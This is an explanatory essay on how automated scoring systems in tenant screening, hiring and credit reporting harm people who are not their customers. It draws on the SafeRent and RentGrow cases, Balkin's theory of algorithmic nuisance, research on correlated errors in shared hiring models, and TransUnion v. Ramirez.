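# Harms of Algorithmic Decisions to Third Parties: Reputation, Due Process and Manipulation

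## Who bears the cost of an automated decision without being its customer?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score, label or recommendation that someone else uses to make one. Landlords use such systems to screen tenants, employers to sort job applications, lenders to set loan terms, and public authorities to grade exams or advise courts on bail. The operator is the organisation that uses the system to decide about people, and the vendor is the company that builds it or sells its scores to operators. The people being judged are often customers of neither. They did not choose the system and may not know it exists, but they suffer much of the harm when it errs or when a great many operators rely on it. Lawyers and regulators have argued for about ten years over what operators and vendors owe them.

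Mary Louis became one of these people in the spring of 2021, when she applied for a flat at Granada Highlands in Massachusetts. She held a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of a tenant's rent. More than two months later, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the management company emailed her to say that an outside screening service "has denied your tenancy". Her score was below the required minimum of 443. The email gave no further explanation, and she had no way to appeal. Her son, who was also named on the voucher, had a high credit score, but that did not help. She eventually rented a flat that cost $200 more.

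The vendor is SafeRent Solutions, which calculated the score. The operator, which Jurimatic's *Mary Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC, et al* identifies as Metropolitan Management Group, bought the score and acted on it. Louis is the third party. SafeRent's statement in *Mass rental applicants using housing vouchers settle discrimination lawsuit* (2024) describes its core mission as "giving housing providers the tools they need to screen applicants", so its customers are almost certainly housing providers. It was less clear who had made the decision. The landlord's email attributed the decision to the screening service, while SafeRent's practice was to send a report and leave the choice to the landlord.

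Louis sued, and SafeRent asked the judge to dismiss the case. Her lawyers and the US Justice Department replied that the score still influenced who got housing, and the judge let those claims go ahead. Fortune (2024) reported that the court approved a settlement in November 2024, in which SafeRent agreed to pay over $2.2 million without admitting fault. The company also agreed to stop showing its score in certain cases, including for applicants with vouchers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024) covers voucher holders across the state who lost housing on or after 25 May 2021 because of a SafeRent score.

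### Which losses are external costs

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction and is not reflected in the price. The textbook case is a factory that pollutes. Suppose a mill spends $500 to make a tonne of steel and sells it for $520 to a buyer who values it at exactly that. The smoke from making that tonne does $40 of damage to the neighbours' paint, washing and lungs. The mill gains $20, the buyer breaks even and the neighbours lose $40, so each tonne leaves people as a whole $20 worse off. The mill keeps producing because it does not have to pay for the damage.

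When a landlord buys a tenant score, the price covers the vendor's data and computing but not the weeks the applicant may spend waiting or her search for somewhere else to live.

Not every rejected applicant has borne an external cost, though. If two people want one flat and the landlord correctly picks the one who is better able to pay, the winner gains what the other loses. The same is true when a rival outbids a firm or a better-qualified candidate gets a job. Economists call such effects pecuniary, meaning that they move a benefit from one person to another through the market and destroy nothing. Counting them as harms would mean condemning competition in general.

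Wrongful rejections (suitable people turned away, or innocent people flagged) are hard to classify because somebody else usually gets the flat. Suppose it is worth $300 a month more to the rejected applicant than her next best option, and $200 more to the person who moves in instead. She has lost $300, but the net loss is $100, plus whatever the longer search cost her. Louis's extra $200 is similarly ambiguous, since her loss was another landlord's gain. One person's loss can therefore overstate the external cost of a mistake, but it can also badly understate it, for instance if the low score also counts against her with later landlords. The net sum is not all that matters either, since a rule against racial discrimination still applies when someone else is happy to take the flat.

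Automated decisions can also benefit people who are not their customers, including the applicant. A screen that keeps out a tenant who would have flooded the building benefits the neighbours, who did not pay for it. Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, is a critic of these systems, but Slaughter, Kopec and Batal (2021) acknowledge in *Algorithms and Economic Justice* that algorithms could spread opportunities more broadly and soften the biases of human decision-makers. A fair assessment of a tenant score therefore compares it with the method, possibly just intuition, that the landlord would have used without it.

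### Duties to customers and duties to strangers

The price does not account for the applicant, and much of the law does not cover her for a related reason, which is that its duties depend on a relationship she does not have. Jack Balkin, a professor of constitutional law at Yale, focused on this gap in a lecture at Ohio State University on 27 October 2016, published the next year as *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*.

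Balkin's starting point was the information fiduciary. A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or a lawyer, on whom a client depends and whose work the client cannot easily check, so the law demands care and loyalty. Balkin calls fiduciaries who also gather sensitive information about their clients information fiduciaries. He argued that search engines, social networks and internet providers belong in this class because they know far more about their users than their users know about them. He would give such companies lighter duties than a doctor's and would, for example, let them earn money from personal data. Their central duty, according to Balkin (2018) in *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society*, is not to behave "like con artists", winning people's trust to get information and then using it against them.

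None of this would have helped Louis, because she had not signed up for anything with SafeRent and had no relationship of trust with it. For people in her position, Balkin (2017) proposed a separate duty to the public at large, under which a company may not use its advantage in data and computing power to push the harm from its decisions onto "innocent third parties". He called a breach of this duty algorithmic nuisance, by analogy with pollution.

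Balkin (2024), in *As Três Leis da Robótica na Era do Big Data*, a Portuguese translation of the lecture, points to *MacPherson v. Buick*, a precedent for duties that extend beyond contracts. That 1916 New York decision let a driver sue the maker of a defective car although he had bought it from a dealer. Algorithmic nuisance has no such precedent. Balkin proposed both it and the information fiduciary, and he said that the law did not yet treat online companies as fiduciaries.

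If third parties are owed a separate duty, the term needs a definition. A third party is someone affected by a system who is not a customer of the operator or vendor responsible for the harm. Some cases are hard to classify under this definition.

Balkin treats applicants for jobs, credit and mortgages as strangers, at least until a relationship begins. That seems right even for a job applicant who approached the employer herself. She may have had to open an account on the vendor's website and accept its terms, which arguably gives her a contract, but the employer pays for the sorting and the vendor answers to the employer. The applicant is not a customer, so she cannot threaten to take her business elsewhere.

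A borrower is harder to classify when her own bank refuses her a higher credit limit after relying on a score from an outside credit bureau. Her status depends on whose mistake caused the refusal. If the bureau mixed up her file with that of someone with the same name, she is a third party, because she never hired the bureau. If the score was accurate and the bank misread it, she is a customer with a complaint against her own bank.

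Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a named plumber has a conviction for fraud. The answer becomes part of an automated decision once the user relies on it and hires someone else. The plumber is a third party and had no dealings with anyone involved. He would still be a third party if he subscribed to the same chatbot, because his subscription paid for his own answers and not for the one that lost him the job. A literal reading of the definition would exclude him, so "customer" has to mean a customer in the particular use of the system that caused the harm.

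Relatives are probably the clearest example of people affected without being customers. Anyone who shares genetic data also shares some of their family's. *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, by the law scholar Sylvia Lu (2025), takes this example from the privacy scholar Daniel Solove. When a man sends his saliva to a testing company, the company can also draw conclusions about his sister, who is not a customer and may have decided against testing. If an insurer raised her premium because of those conclusions, she would have had no dealings with the testing company, and quite possibly no idea that it had information about her.

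The word "customer" poorly describes people whom a government judges, because they cannot go to another provider. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United Kingdom replaced its A-level exams, which largely decide university admission, with grades from an algorithm. Critics objected, as Slaughter and colleagues recount, that the inputs counted against pupils at lower-performing schools, and the government withdrew the grades after widespread protests.

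Such pupils count as third parties when we add up the harms. But Balkin holds that a government owes care and loyalty to everyone it governs, which makes them more like a doctor's patients than like strangers. That would give them a stronger claim than Louis had, at least in principle. Balkin also doubts that people can avoid private operators, since escaping their scores would mean giving up the search for work, housing and medical care.

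### What kinds of harm

In the same lecture, Balkin sorts the damage into five harms. He sets aside physical injuries, such as those from self-driving cars, and the indignity of surveillance.

- Damage to reputation: the system marks a person as a risk, or puts her in a category that others look down on, as when a shop's software labels someone a customer who will return too many goods.
- Discrimination: because of that label, the operator refuses a person something it offers to others, or charges her more for it. A declined credit card is an example.
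- Pressure to conform: people change how they behave or present themselves so as to look less risky to the software. A tenant might take out a credit card she does not need, just to build up a record.
- Manipulation: an operator uses its predictions to steer people into choices that benefit the operator and do them no good. Facebook, in an example from the law scholar Jonathan Zittrain, could sway its users' votes in a national election, and people without an account would have to live with the result.
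- Lack of due process: the person cannot find out how the decision came about, answer it, or hold anyone responsible, which was Louis's position when she read that her score was too low.

Balkin's 2018 essay links these five harms in a sequence. Classification creates a reputation, which makes discrimination, conformity and manipulation possible, and without due process, nobody interrupts the sequence. Louis experienced much of this sequence in one application.

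Two later lists classify the harms differently. Slaughter and colleagues sort them by cause. Three of their six harms come from design faults: faulty inputs, faulty conclusions and inadequate testing. The other three, which can arise even from a sophisticated system, are proxy discrimination (sorting people by a neutral-looking stand-in for a trait such as race), surveillance capitalism (Shoshana Zuboff's name for the mass harvesting of behavioural data to capture attention and make money from it) and weaker competition. Lu sorts by the interest harmed and lists four primary harms, to privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. She adds two aggravating factors, opacity and insufficient accountability, which let small harms accumulate unnoticed.

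| Harm | Balkin | Slaughter and colleagues | Lu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged reputation | Own heading | No heading | No heading |
| Discrimination | Own heading | Proxy discrimination, and a frequent result of design faults | Equality |
| Pressure to conform | Own heading | No heading | No heading |
| Manipulation | Own heading | Part of surveillance capitalism | Autonomy |
| Lack of due process | Own heading | No heading | The two aggravating factors |
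| Loss of privacy | Set aside | Part of surveillance capitalism | Own heading |
| Danger to health or safety | Set aside | No heading | Own heading |
| Weaker competition | No heading | Own heading | No heading |

The list by cause is probably the most useful to a regulator, because "failure to test" refers to something a company could have done but did not. It is less useful to a person who wants to know why a landlord turned her down. Lu's list is the broadest, but much of what it covers, such as teenagers' compulsive use of social media, happens to a company's own users. She also says that people who avoid these products are not safe from them, and mentions college applicants and anyone who walks past a facial recognition camera.

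Balkin and Lu disagree mainly about due process. Even if Louis's score had been perfectly accurate, she would still have been harmed on Balkin's list, because she could not see the reasons for it or answer them. If opacity only aggravates other harms, as Lu holds, it is harder to say what she has lost.

### Discrimination, with and without intent

All three lists include discrimination, but they don't define it in quite the same way. Balkin's definition is wide enough to cover any sorting that leaves one person worse off than another, and every score is meant to sort people this way. Discrimination law is narrower and covers particular traits, such as race or sex. The familiar form is deliberate, as when a landlord turns a family away because they are Black. Louis's case rested on the other form, disparate impact, in which a rule that never mentions race still falls much more heavily on one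 racial group without adequate justification. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*, she claimed that the score relied on factors that disproportionately disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, from her side's lawyers at Cohen Milstein, partly blames the use of credit history, which includes debts unrelated to renting. For example, if 20 percent of one group and 40 percent of another carry old card debts (these numbers are invented), and both groups pay their rent equally well, a score that rejects people for card debt turns away twice as large a share of the second group without selecting better tenants. Because the case settled, no court decided whether SafeRent's score did this.

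Software can discriminate without anyone intending it. Amazon trained a hiring tool on past résumés, most of which came from men, and the tool learned to favor men. Slaughter and colleagues report that engineers tried to correct the pattern but it kept returning, and Amazon dropped the tool before using it. In health care, Lu describes a widely used risk score that placed Black patients in lower-risk groups than their often poorer health warranted, which could keep them from getting treatment. Balkin uses the term "homunculus fallacy" for the belief that a little person inside the program has good or bad intentions. It makes more sense to examine the people who chose the data and the goal, though they may have had no bad motive either. Balkin also discusses the law scholar Andrew Selbst's point that every way of setting up the problem involves trade-offs, and there may be no neutral version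 of the system to compare with the real one. If so, discrimination by software is often a matter of degree, and a yes-or-no test will miss much of it.

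## How does a system that suits its operator impose costs on others?

In a hypothetical example, an employer has 100 posts and 10,000 applicants, 2,000 of whom could do the job. It buys a screening tool that passes 200 people, 180 of them suitable. The tool works very well for the employer, which fills every post and finds that nine in ten of the people it interviews could do the job, against two in ten if it had drawn names at random. But the tool has also marked 1,820 of the 2,000 suitable applicants, or 91 percent, as unsuitable.

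An employer loses nothing by rejecting a suitable applicant as long as another suitable person takes the post, but letting an unsuitable applicant through wastes an interview or leads to a bad hire. A company that only wants to fill a certain number of places can therefore reasonably choose a screen that produces many wrongful rejections and few bad hires. Balkin distinguishes this from ordinary carelessness, such as using skewed data or a badly designed model.

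With 100 posts, even a perfect screen would leave 1,900 suitable people without one, so it would be wrong to count 1,820 lost jobs. The added harm comes from what the screen recorded about these people. A perfect screen would have recorded them as suitable but not needed, whereas this one recorded nearly all of them as unsuitable. The harm may go no further than some discouragement if the employer deletes the file, but if the employer or its vendor keeps it, the harm depends on who uses it next.

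The mark is also very weak evidence. Of the 9,800 people who failed the screen, 1,820 (18.6 percent) were suitable, compared with 20 percent of all applicants. A later employer therefore learns almost nothing about a person from a failure, though it can learn a lot from a pass.

Real screens can have a similar weakness. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines pymetrics, a vendor whose online games measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and appetite for risk. To build a model for a client, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 people already in the job as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. A low score therefore meant that an applicant played less like the current staff and more like people in general. It did not show that she would do the job badly. In the version of the output that the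 study used, scores of 0.49 and 0.05 both became "do not recommend". About 42 percent of applications got that label, and with some 2,400 applications for the average position, a recruiter was unlikely to look at them again.

### One score, many decisions

Balkin points out that companies can save money by buying databases and importing judgments that other companies have already made. They then use those judgments in decisions the original companies never had in mind. Credit scores are a familiar example. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a Harvard workshop report, observes that people cite a score's success in one setting to justify using it in another, and that credit scores are now used well beyond what their inventors imagined. Mistakes in credit and background files spread in the same way.

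Suppose a second employer obtains the list from the invented example and skips everyone who failed. It rejects 1,820 of the 2,000 suitable people because of a mark that barely changed the odds. This might still suit the employer if the remaining names are enough to fill its posts.

The vendor pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any further application within 330 days, so someone who played badly because she was ill kept that result for almost eleven months. Different clients usually had different models, which could weigh the same results differently, but Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company. The few applicants who applied to two employers sharing a model got the same score at both, though they would reasonably have thought they had two chances.

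Rejection can also create the record that justifies the next rejection, most simply by leaving a gap in employment. A person whom every employer screens out stays unemployed for longer, and labor economists have found that long unemployment itself lowers the chance of an interview. A later employer may then treat a two-year gap as a reflection on her, although earlier screens produced it.

A related problem arises when the system learns from its own decisions. If the police send more officers to a district because software predicts crime there, they will probably make more arrests there, and the next version of the software learns from those arrests. Something similar could happen with a hiring model trained on current employees, because after a few years many of them will be people the previous model let through.

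A person the system rejects never gets the chance to prove it wrong. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, mostly defend shared algorithms, but they consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to them. In their example, the first few recruiters on a recruitment platform happen to scroll past someone's profile. The platform's software treats this as a sign of low quality and stops showing her profile to others, so it never gets any evidence in her favor.

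Hedden and Raghavan simulated the problem with two options of unknown quality and 1,000 people choosing in turn, each taking whichever option had the better average so far. If the better option had an unlucky start, people stopped trying it. This happened less often when the population was split into groups that did not share results, since one group's bad luck did not deter the others. Platforms can reduce the problem by deliberately showing some lower-ranked candidates, and the large ones do this to some extent. Hedden and Raghavan also cite work with a Fortune 500 company's hiring data, in which an algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates whose quality was uncertain chose a more diverse group than algorithms that ranked people only by estimated quality. But an employer that takes a chance on an unproven candidate bears the risk, while much of the benefit goes to the candidate and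 her later employers.

### When employers make the same mistakes

One employer's mistake can spread when others copy it. Employers can also make the same mistakes without copying each other, known as correlated errors, if they use the same model or models built from the same data.

The same 2,000 suitable people might all apply to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects half of them. If the employers err independently, each person has a 1 in 32 chance (one half to the fifth power) of being rejected by all five, which amounts to about 63 people. If all five use one model, they all reject the same 1,000 people.

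| Employers rejecting the person | People, independent errors (rounded) | People, one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 1,000 |
| One | 313 | 0 |
| Two | 625 | 0 |
| Three | 625 | 0 |
| Four | 313 | 0 |
| All five | 63 | 1,000 |

Both columns contain 5,000 rejections, and each employer has the same error rate in both, so an auditor who checked the employers one at a time would see no difference between the columns.

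Researchers measure the effect by comparing how many people fail everywhere with how many would if errors were independent. In this example the ratio is 16. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) used such a ratio to test whether shared training data causes the problem. They built models for related tasks, such as predicting employment, income and health insurance from US census records, and trained them either on data from the same people or on data from different people in the same population. Error rates were nearly identical, but sharing data generally made the models fail the same individuals more often. The effect appeared much weaker when measured across racial groups than across individuals, so an audit by race could easily miss it.

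Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks) had mixed effects on how often models made the same errors. On photographs of faces, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models adapted from a shared one. A common supplier is therefore a reason to check for correlated errors, but not proof of them.

Commercial systems can fail on the same inputs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examines three years of test results for systems sold by companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. It covers eleven datasets of speech commands, facial expressions and the sentiment of written text, with three systems tested on each. In all eleven, the systems failed together more often than chance would predict. On one dataset of spoken digits,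 the three error rates were about 22, 26 and 47 percent. If the errors had been independent, 2.7 percent of the recordings would have been misclassified by all three systems, but the actual figure was 12.9 percent.

Improving one system did little for the cases that both its rivals also got wrong. Such cases made up 27 percent of the errors it could have fixed, but only about 10 percent of those it did fix. Some of the overlap in errors may arise because certain cases are hard for any system, and the comparison with chance does not account for this. Toups and colleagues reply that difficulty depends on who is judging, and that they had no trouble labeling the pictures of faces that every system got wrong.

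Employers can now use language models to read résumés, which raises the same worry. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed hundreds of public models. The 2026 hiring study cites their work in warning that different companies' products can reject the same people when the products share training data, an architecture or a base model. An employer that buys from a different vendor may therefore get less independence than it expects.

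### Evidence from four million applications

The pymetrics data come closest to a direct test in hiring. They cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. Bommasani and colleagues could follow the same person across employers, which is impossible in a study of a single company. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendations. If each position had independently rejected the average 42 percent of applicants, about 3 percent would have received none. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate in their own comparison, and found that complete rejection was more common than chance would predict at every number of applications.

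Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 percent failed at all ten. That is only about 21 people, so the figure is uncertain.

The researchers compared pymetrics with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, most of which presumably did not share a vendor. In that experiment, complete rejection was about as common as chance predicts, so the researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may result from centralized screening. The comparison is probably weaker than it seems, because the experiment's designers deliberately made the invented applicants equally appealing, which left employers few real differences to agree about. Real applicants differ in ways that many employers care about, so some would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer judged alone.

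The study also did not measure how good the applicants were, so its results do not show how many of the rejections were wrongful. It does not show employers' final decisions either, although a person without a recommendation was very likely not hired.

It also found racial differences that pooled figures hid. US regulators look more closely when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the selection rate for Black applicants comfortably passed this test. When positions were examined separately, about 11 percent failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants who reported their race. A bias audit that pools a vendor's clients could miss these differences.

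### Does sharing a model leave more people out?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) argues that employers can also lose from sharing a model. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with some error, or buy a more accurate ranking that its rival can also buy. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Under two conditions that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider intuitive, the bought ranking can be accurate enough that both firms choose it, yet they hire worse people on average than if neither had.

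If both firms use the bought ranking, the firm that hires second gets the next name on the same list, with the same errors in it, whereas its own ranking would have given it a fresh opinion. Suppose the bought ranking is just accurate enough to make up for losing that opinion, so that a firm whose rival has bought it does equally well by buying it or by using its own judgment. A firm using its own judgment would do better if its rival did the same, because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. If the bought ranking then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm gains by buying it whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than before it existed.

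This loss is probably modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. But welfare in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model is the total value of the people hired. It doesn't include the loss to someone whom neither firm hires, which could be large even when the loss in total welfare is small.

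Hedden and Raghavan defend shared models more directly by arguing that if the five employers in the earlier example have 100 posts each, they will hire 500 people whether or not they share a ranking. With a shared ranking, the first employer takes the people at the top and the second moves down the list, so rejection by one employer no longer means rejection by all. The gap between 63 and 1,000 means more unemployment only if employers refuse everyone below a fixed score and leave posts empty. This seems right, so the example does not show that 937 more people would be out of work. The same applies to the rejected tenant, whose flat goes to somebody else.

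But the reply depends on there being a fixed number of places. Banks can use speech recognition to verify a caller's identity. If every commercial system mishears her, she loses access to her account and nobody else gains access as a result. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument fits jobs, loans and college places better than settings without this kind of competition, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

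The same people might also lose every time. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm responds to new credentials and recent work, and they regard a system that ranks people only on things they cannot change as a caricature. The pymetrics rule was a mild version of such a system, since an applicant could not change her game results for 330 days.

Human judges share biases too. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents, so every employer can reject the same person even when none of them uses software. When Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with diagnostic models, the doctors were right and wrong on the same cases more often than the models were. However, the models' results matched one another more on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the doctors' did not. Software can also improve on the people it replaces,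 as in a case CCC describes where résumé screening reduced discrimination against candidates from unusual backgrounds.

A shared model might therefore be worth having if it is accurate enough, but it must be very accurate to avoid increasing the number of suitable applicants whom every employer rejects. Suppose the five employers replace their independent screens, which each wrongly reject half of the suitable applicants, with one shared model that wrongly rejects a fifth. Total wrongful rejections fall from 5,000 to 2,000, but the number of suitable applicants rejected by all five employers rises from 63 to 400. The shared model would need an error rate of about 3 percent to bring that number back to 63.

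Pooling the firms' estimates could ease this trade-off. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan averaged the firms' separate estimates into one shared ranking, which produced better hires than either separate rankings or an ordinary shared one. But each firm would have to keep making its own estimate, and firms buy a screen in large part to avoid that work.

### The cost of looking acceptable

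People who expect a machine to judge them change what they do, most simply by applying more often. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. All 939 people with usable results were recommended by at least 52 models, but people cannot apply everywhere. When the researchers limited each person to positions connected to her own by shared applicants, she needed 25 applications to bring the risk of complete rejection below one in a thousand. If the models' errors had been independent, 10 would have been enough. The extra 15 applications place little burden on employers, and a recommendation only means that a recruiter will read her application.

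Another response is to try to raise the score. Job seekers can already find websites that list keywords for a résumé. Some of this effort is useful, as when someone learns a skill the job requires, but much of it changes only the person's score.

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Suppose every suitable applicant scores at least 60 and every unsuitable one scores less, so the employer sets the passing score at 60. Then a coaching firm starts selling a $100 course that adds ten points and teaches nothing useful. Unsuitable people who score in the fifties buy it and pass. The employer notices and raises the passing score to 70, so once again only suitable people pass. But suitable people who score between 60 and 69 without the course now have to spend $100 to get an interview that used to be free, and those who cannot afford it are wrongly rejected.

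When firms share a screening model, applicants can have a stronger incentive to game it. In another theoretical model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, from 2020, gaming a test raises a person's score on that test by a lot and on other tests not at all, while real improvement raises every score a little. Gaming therefore helps most when there is only one test. Hedden and Raghavan point out that having many tests doesn't guarantee less gaming, since an applicant can concentrate on one firm's test. They also doubt that variety is fairer, because people who can prepare for several tests or send out more applications tend to be richer, although unemployed people may have more time.

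Besides money and time, people lose some freedom to the pressure to conform, one of Balkin's five harms, even if they never receive a bad score. In *Algorithmic Legal Metrics*, Burk (2021) draws on sociological research into credit scores and law school rankings to argue that scoring leads people into a harmful kind of self-surveillance. How much freedom people lose is uncertain, partly because there is no record of the risks they chose not to take.

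Burk also argues that openness about how a score works can make matters worse. The coaching example suggests one reason: people can pay to raise their scores only once they know what earns points. But secrecy can also hurt applicants, because someone who doesn't know whether the games reward caution or daring has to guess, and she may give up things that would never have counted against her.

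## How do scores, labels and false matches damage a reputation?

People try to look acceptable to a scoring system because others act on the result. Reputational harm can likewise be defined as others treating a person worse because of information that a system produced about her. Older definitions often concern beliefs. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, whom Katell (2020) quotes in *Reflections on Algorithmic Reputation*, calls reputation "a shared, or collective perception about a person". Katell prefers to describe a process in which an assessor gathers information, interprets it according to their own values and passes the judgment on. Treatment is easier to observe than belief, and people lose flats or jobs because of how others treat them.

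The definition leaves open whether the worse treatment is justified. A bookkeeper may lose a job offer because a background check turns up her conviction for fraud, and few people would object.

Balkin describes two ways algorithms can damage a person's reputation: by rating her as a risk and by assigning her to a group. The risk can be almost anything that costs an operator money, such as her committing a crime, using a lot of social services, or looking at advertisements without buying anything. Balkin regards such a rating as a kind of stigma. A group label identifies the people she supposedly resembles and may involve no prediction. Suppose a data company labels a woman "rents, lives alone, moved recently". None of this is an insult, but an insurer that has lost money on such customers may charge her more.

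A person can answer a risk rating with evidence about herself, such as ten years of rent paid on time. That evidence may not help against a group label, because she does belong to the group and objects only to what people conclude from it. Many labels both rate a person's risk and place her in a group. In *The Scored Society* (2014), the law scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale describe algorithms that sort people into good prospects or "deadbeats, shirkers, menaces".

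### Records that are false, misread or true only on average

Marco Fernandez returned from a US Navy deployment in 2018 and applied for a flat in Maryland. As the federal appeals judge Rushing (2024) recounts in *Fernandez v. RentGrow, Inc*, the vendor RentGrow sent the landlord a report with California criminal records and a recommendation to reject him. The landlord rejected him, but approved him two days later, after Fernandez explained that the records were not his.

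In the University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don’t Always Check Out* (2024), the criminologist Robert Stewart describes a man who had two drug convictions from decades ago and had once used an alias. Someone with a far longer record had used a similar alias, and for decades the man was wrongly linked to that person's charges, including attempted murder. Stewart thinks this helps to explain why the man always had trouble finding a decent job. It is hard to say how much, since his own convictions would have put off some employers anyway.

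Even a match on full name and date of birth can be false. insideARM, a trade publication, reports that a man with a twin brother sued a background-check company over a ticket on his report. The court's file listed the brothers' names as aliases. The judges rejected his arguments, noting that he did not claim the company knew he was a twin.

An accurate record can do similar damage if people misread it. According to The Appeal, many background checks do not show whether an arrest ended in a conviction. Suppose the police arrest a man at the scene of a fight, learn that he was trying to stop it and let him go. The entry "arrested for assault" is true, but a landlord who takes it as proof of violence will turn him away. His reputation has suffered, though it is less clear who is responsible. The landlord drew the wrong conclusion, but the background check vendor could have predicted that mistake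 and left out the fact that would have prevented it.

Statistically sound scores are even harder to judge. Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants with a certain score would fall behind on the rent, and the vendor correctly reports their risk as 30 percent. If a landlord refuses all 100, 70 people who would have paid on time lose the flat because of the score, so the definition counts them as harmed. But they have no false entry to dispute, and nobody can tell in advance which 70 they are. A landlord relying on intuition might have turned away even more good tenants. The harm to the 70 doesn't show that the vendor or the landlord did anything wrong.

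### Why only some of the people TransUnion flagged could sue

American courts have mostly asked instead whether a false label reached anyone. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in June 2021. TransUnion, one of the three major US credit bureaus, added an alert to the files of people who might be on a list kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The list names terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals with whom US companies generally may not do business. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* notes that the company compared only names. Anyone who shared a name with a person on the list could be flagged as a "potential match".

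Sergio Ramirez learned that he had been labeled a potential match when he tried to buy a car and the dealer ran a credit check. He followed up with TransUnion, which sent him two mailings that again described him as a potential match. Howe's *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* reports that he sued on behalf of the 8,185 people who had received similar mailings over about six months in 2011. He relied on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible.

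A jury sided with him and awarded each class member $984.22 in statutory damages, which the law allows without proof of loss, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages (Solove and Citron, 2021, *Standing and Privacy Harms*). An appeals court later cut the total from just over $60 million to $40 million. TransUnion then asked the Supreme Court to throw out the class action on the grounds that there was no guarantee every member had suffered an injury that the Constitution recognizes.

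The dispute was about standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, which requires a concrete injury. The injury can be intangible, but it must resemble a harm that American courts have traditionally recognized. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that these requirements apply even when Congress has passed a law letting people sue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared the alerts to defamation, which requires that a damaging statement reach a third person.

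The 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue, but the other 6,332, whose reports it had not sent out during the period the case covered, could not. As Troutman Pepper's *Supreme Court Decision* (2021) explains, the majority considered a misleading statement close enough to a false one that even an alert about a "potential" match could be compared to defamation. The majority likened an alert that stayed in TransUnion's files to a defamatory letter left in its writer's desk drawer. Only Ramirez could sue over the mailings, because nobody else had shown that they opened theirs.

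Justice Clarence Thomas wrote a dissent that the three liberal justices joined. He argued that courts had long allowed people to sue over a violation of their private rights without showing damage. A landowner could sue a trespasser who broke nothing, and the first Congress let copyright holders recover damages without proving a loss. TransUnion owed its duty of accuracy to each person in its files, so in his view a breach of that duty was enough to let that person sue.

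Justice Elena Kagan, in a separate dissent, accepted that plaintiffs need a concrete injury but thought these plaintiffs had one. *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision* highlights her question of why it is speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports will sell one. Her point has some force, because in about six months TransUnion sent out reports on more than one in five of the people it had flagged. If the alerts had stayed in place for years, many of the remaining 6,332 would probably have applied for a loan or a flat and had their reports sent out too. The majority answered that a risk that never materializes is not a concrete injury.

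Solove and Citron object that a stored label can do damage before anyone sends it. If a woman knows that her credit file wrongly shows a bankruptcy, she would be wise not to apply for a loan until the bureau corrects it. Someone flagged as a possible terrorist might not bother to apply for a job, and by the time the error is fixed, the job will probably be gone. These losses aren't quite reputational harm as defined here, because nobody else has treated the person differently yet, and they are closer to Balkin's pressure to conform. They also depend on the person knowing about the label, and someone who never opened TransUnion's mailing had no reason to hold back.

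After the ruling, a person who finds a false label in a credit bureau's files can dispute it, but she generally cannot get damages in federal court just because the label is there. She may do better in a state court. Solove and Citron point out that state courts do not have the same restrictive rules, though they worry that the federal reasoning will spread. The position is different if the company acts on its own label. A bank that wrongly flags a customer and closes her account has harmed her even if nobody outside the bank sees the flag.

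### Can a label harm someone if nobody reads it?

Fernandez's report also contained an OFAC alert. RentGrow flagged anyone whose first and last names were each within one or two characters of a name on OFAC's list. The possible match for Marco Fernandez was Mario Alberto Fernandez Santana of Zapopan, Mexico, who was seven years older and had links to a drug trafficking organization. Comparing dates of birth would have ruled out the match.

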